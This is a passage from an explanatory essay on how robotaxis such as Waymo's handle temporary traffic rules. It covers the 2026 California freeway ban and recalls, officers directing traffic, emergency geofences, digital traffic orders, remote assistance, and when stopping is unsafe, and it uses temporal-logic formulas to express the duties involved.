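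On the same day, Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides in its other markets but continued freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). On November 19 it filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and at the end of November Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy for it. In the meantime, the cars stayed off freeways.

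Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. The ban is a simple static constraint, like the school-hours pause that Austin's school district requested. It doesn't depend on the car recognizing anything unusual, because a map is enough to keep the car off a freeway. The ban doesn't address cones on city streets, where Waymo still provides more than half a million trips a week.

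### An officer who disappears behind a truck

The other recall filed on November 19 concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that it followed a collision, which AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes using details from the recall filing. On May 8, 2026, a Waymo stopped when an officer signalled it to. Cross traffic then blocked its view of the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

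*NHTSA SGO crash report*, Platform Aeronaut's copy of a crash report to the agency, probably covers the same event. It describes a similar collision in Austin that month, at 8 mph and with no reported injuries.

The car recognized the order and initially obeyed it. What happened next is what one would expect from a rule such as:

always (*stop-signal-visible* → *waiting*)

When traffic hides the officer, *stop-signal-visible* becomes false and the duty to wait ends. But an officer's order remains in force when a driver can no longer see the officer. The temporal operator "until" can express this:

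always (*stop-signal-seen* → (*waiting* until *released*))

A car stopped by a police officer waits until it is released, and an engineer has to define what counts as release. A wave from the officer should count, but officers also walk away when the job is done and leave traffic to the ordinary signals. If the officer disappears from view, the software has to determine whether the officer has left or is behind a truck. It can check the place where the officer was standing. If a truck now blocks the view of that spot, the car should keep waiting. If the spot is visible and empty, the officer has moved but may not have left.

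Waymo began sending out a fix in mid-September, about four months after the crash, and finished on November 6. The recall filing became public only later, partly because the company and NHTSA had been discussing how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control.

### Police scenes and blocked emergency crews

The highway patrol was running a traffic break on Interstate 280, in which patrol cars with flashing lights slow all the traffic behind them, often by weaving across the lanes. Rivers reports that the Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down.

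A traffic break has no sign. Drivers have to infer from the patrol cars' movements that they must stay behind, and software that detects only slow vehicles will try to pass them. An engineer would find it hard to define *traffic-break*, but if a permanent hard limit had let the car enter the shoulder only to stop, the planner would have rejected the move onto the shoulder without having to interpret what the police were doing. The car could still have passed the patrol cars in an open lane.

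SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* mentions a Waymo that drove through a police standoff. The duty that applied depends on whether the police had closed the street or signalled traffic to keep out. If they had done neither, the car may have broken no specific rule. A human driver would probably turn round on seeing officers crouching behind their patrol cars. The general duty of care requires this, but it is as hard to formalize here as on a sidewalk in Wisconsin.

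A stopped car can also obstruct emergency crews. Jian and colleagues cite a report of a Waymo that stopped illegally, blocked the road and hindered crews responding to an emergency. California's Vehicle Code, like other states' codes, requires drivers to make way for an emergency vehicle by pulling over to the right-hand edge of the road, clear of any intersection, and stopping. A car standing in the middle of the road would satisfy a formula that requires only *stopped*.

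The causes in this table are partly inferences, because the public accounts seldom describe what the software detected:

| Incident (2026 unless undated) | Duty | What the car could probably perceive | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix ramps, April | Obey the closure signs | Signs at the ramp | Recognition |
| Bay Area freeway, May | Stay out of the coned-off lane | Cones | Priority, recognition or both |
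| US Route 101, November | Stay out of the closure | Probably cones and signs | Unclear |
| Interstate 280, November | Stay behind the police and off the shoulder | Patrol vehicles moving slowly | No suitable rule, or too low a priority for the shoulder rule |
| Officer directing traffic, May | Wait until released | The officer's signal, then a blocked view | Recognition, because the software lost track of the order |
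| Police standoff, undated | Obey any closure or order, and take due care | Patrol vehicles and officers | Unclear, possibly no specific rule |
| Blocked emergency crews, undated | Make way | Probably sirens and flashing lights | Unclear |

### Telling a car about a temporary rule

A car can learn about a temporary rule from its own sensors, from a digital notice, from a boundary that emergency services set, or from a remote worker.

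| Method | What it can carry | How quickly it updates | If it is missing or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras and other sensors | Gestures, cones, temporary signs | Almost at once, but only within view | The car follows the permanent rule, or obeys someone without authority |
| Digital traffic orders | Closures and temporary limits, with places and times | Well ahead for planned works, perhaps too late for emergencies | The car heads for a closed road, or avoids an open one |
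| Emergency geofence | An area that cars must leave and not enter | The company has two minutes to direct its cars | Cars drive into the scene, or avoid the wrong streets |
| Remote assistance | A person's judgment of an unusual scene | Seconds to minutes, depending on staffing | The car waits, or acts on a wrong answer |

To read a gesture, software typically locates a person's shoulders, elbows and wrists in each camera image and follows them over a second or more, because a single image of a raised arm could show "stop" or the middle of a wave. It then has to decide whether the person is addressing the car and has the authority to direct traffic. A cautious design could obey "stop" from almost anyone but accept "go" against a red light only from someone it has identified as an officer or a flagger. A prankster could then delay the car but not easily send it into cross traffic.

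Digital notices suit planned closures. Britain's Department for Transport has developed a central service for digital traffic regulation orders (D-TRO), where local authorities can publish their orders in a standard data format for mapping companies and vehicle developers. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers require authorities to provide this information. The international counterpart, the ISO 24315 series on the management of electronic traffic regulations (METR), covers how authorities can supply road rules to vehicles in a trustworthy, machine-readable form.

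Such data could have helped in all six Phoenix cases. The construction zones had been planned in advance, so a car with an accurate list of closures would not have needed to read the ramp signs. Waymo's remedy included better use of information about planned works. But an order may permit a lane closure every night for two weeks, while the crew puts out cones on only five of those nights. And when a water main bursts, the cones may be in place before anyone publishes a notice. The safest way to combine the two sources is to treat a lane as closed if either the data or the sensors indicate a closure. This sends some cars on unnecessary detours, but a detour is far less harmful than driving into a work crew.

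A language model that retrieves the law for each situation can wrongly apply a permanent rule where a temporary one is in force. Jian and colleagues warn that a search for work-zone rules may return general speed limits instead of the specific duties at roadworks.

California now lets local emergency officials close an area to autonomous cars. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the rules, which were adopted on April 28, with some taking effect in stages. An official sends the company an electronic notice marking the restricted area, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of receiving it. None of its other cars may enter during the incident, and if any do, the company may have its permit restricted or suspended.

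"Do not enter an active restricted area" is an excellent static constraint, because the car only has to compare its position with a boundary. It would keep a taxi out of a police standoff even if the software could not recognize one. The constraint is harder to apply in the first few minutes, because someone at the scene has to find time to request the boundary, and a car travelling at 25 mph covers 1.3 kilometres in the two minutes allowed for passing it on. Leaving can also be the wrong response for a car already inside if its only way out runs between fire hoses or past an armed suspect, so an officer's order to stay put has to override the general order to leave.

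Remote assistance can deal with scenes that fit no category. The California rules set training and qualification standards for remote staff and require companies to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. A car at 65 mph travels about 870 metres in that time. A remote worker can advise a car already waiting at a cordon, but a car approaching cones on a freeway has to slow down before the answer arrives. Remote staff can also misjudge a scene, as the worker in Michigan did with the school bus.

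### When stopping is dangerous

A robot could be programmed to stop when unsure in all the cases that these methods miss, but whether stopping is safe depends on where the robot is. Stopping works well for a delivery robot on a wide sidewalk, where a stationary robot can hardly injure anyone and pedestrians can walk round it. German law also relies on stopping. It requires a driverless car with no lawful way forward to enter a safe state and ask a supervisor.

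A car that stops on a freeway may be hit from behind. Suppose a car stops in a traffic lane because its software can't interpret some cones. A van behind it changes lanes at the last moment, and the next driver, travelling at 65 mph, first sees the stopped car 60 metres ahead. A driver who reacts after one second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 99 metres to stop, so hits the car at about 48 mph. Even the shoulder is not entirely safe. Human truck drivers who stop there have to put out warning devices, which a driverless truck cannot do. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that federal regulators have allowed driverless trucks to use warning beacons mounted on the cab instead, and that an association of truck drivers criticized this as a relaxation of safety standards.

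Continuing can be just as dangerous. In May 2026 Waymo recalled its cars because, on faster roads, they might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane they might be unable to cross. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) lists loss of control as the risk. A car that detects the water early can brake gently, turn off or pull over, but one that detects it late must either drive into the water or brake hard and risk being hit from behind. No fixed default is right in both cases.

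Stopping for an ambulance helps only if it leaves room to pass. On a narrow street with parked cars on both sides, a car that stops at the sound of a siren blocks the ambulance. It would be better to drive on to the next gap and pull in. A general rule to keep moving when something may be behind the car is no safer, because Waymo's features for staying out of the way of priority vehicles sent its cars past stopped school buses. The car therefore has to work out where the ambulance needs to go.

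Engineers can still put fixed limits on where a car stops. Traffic codes already forbid stopping in places such as intersections and railway crossings, and a map can mark most of them. Jian and colleagues mention a robotaxi from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, that stopped inside an intersection and caused long queues. A better version of "stop when unsure" would be:

always (*unsure* → within 30 seconds *stopped-in-safe-place*)

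The planner would have to keep a safe stopping place within reach at all times. Before entering an intersection, the car would check that it had room to leave on the far side. To stop from a freeway lane, it would slow down and head for the shoulder or the next exit. Sometimes no safe place would be within reach, for example in a tunnel without a shoulder, so the car would also need a ranking of less safe places.

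A self-driving car will sometimes stop in the wrong place, and emergency crews will have to move it. California's rules therefore require companies to give crews access to a manual override and a two-way voice link. A firefighter who knows how to use the override can clear the road without waiting for remote staff. The rules also require training and annual updates to each company's plan for working with emergency crews, since a firefighter may encounter a different company's car at the next fire.
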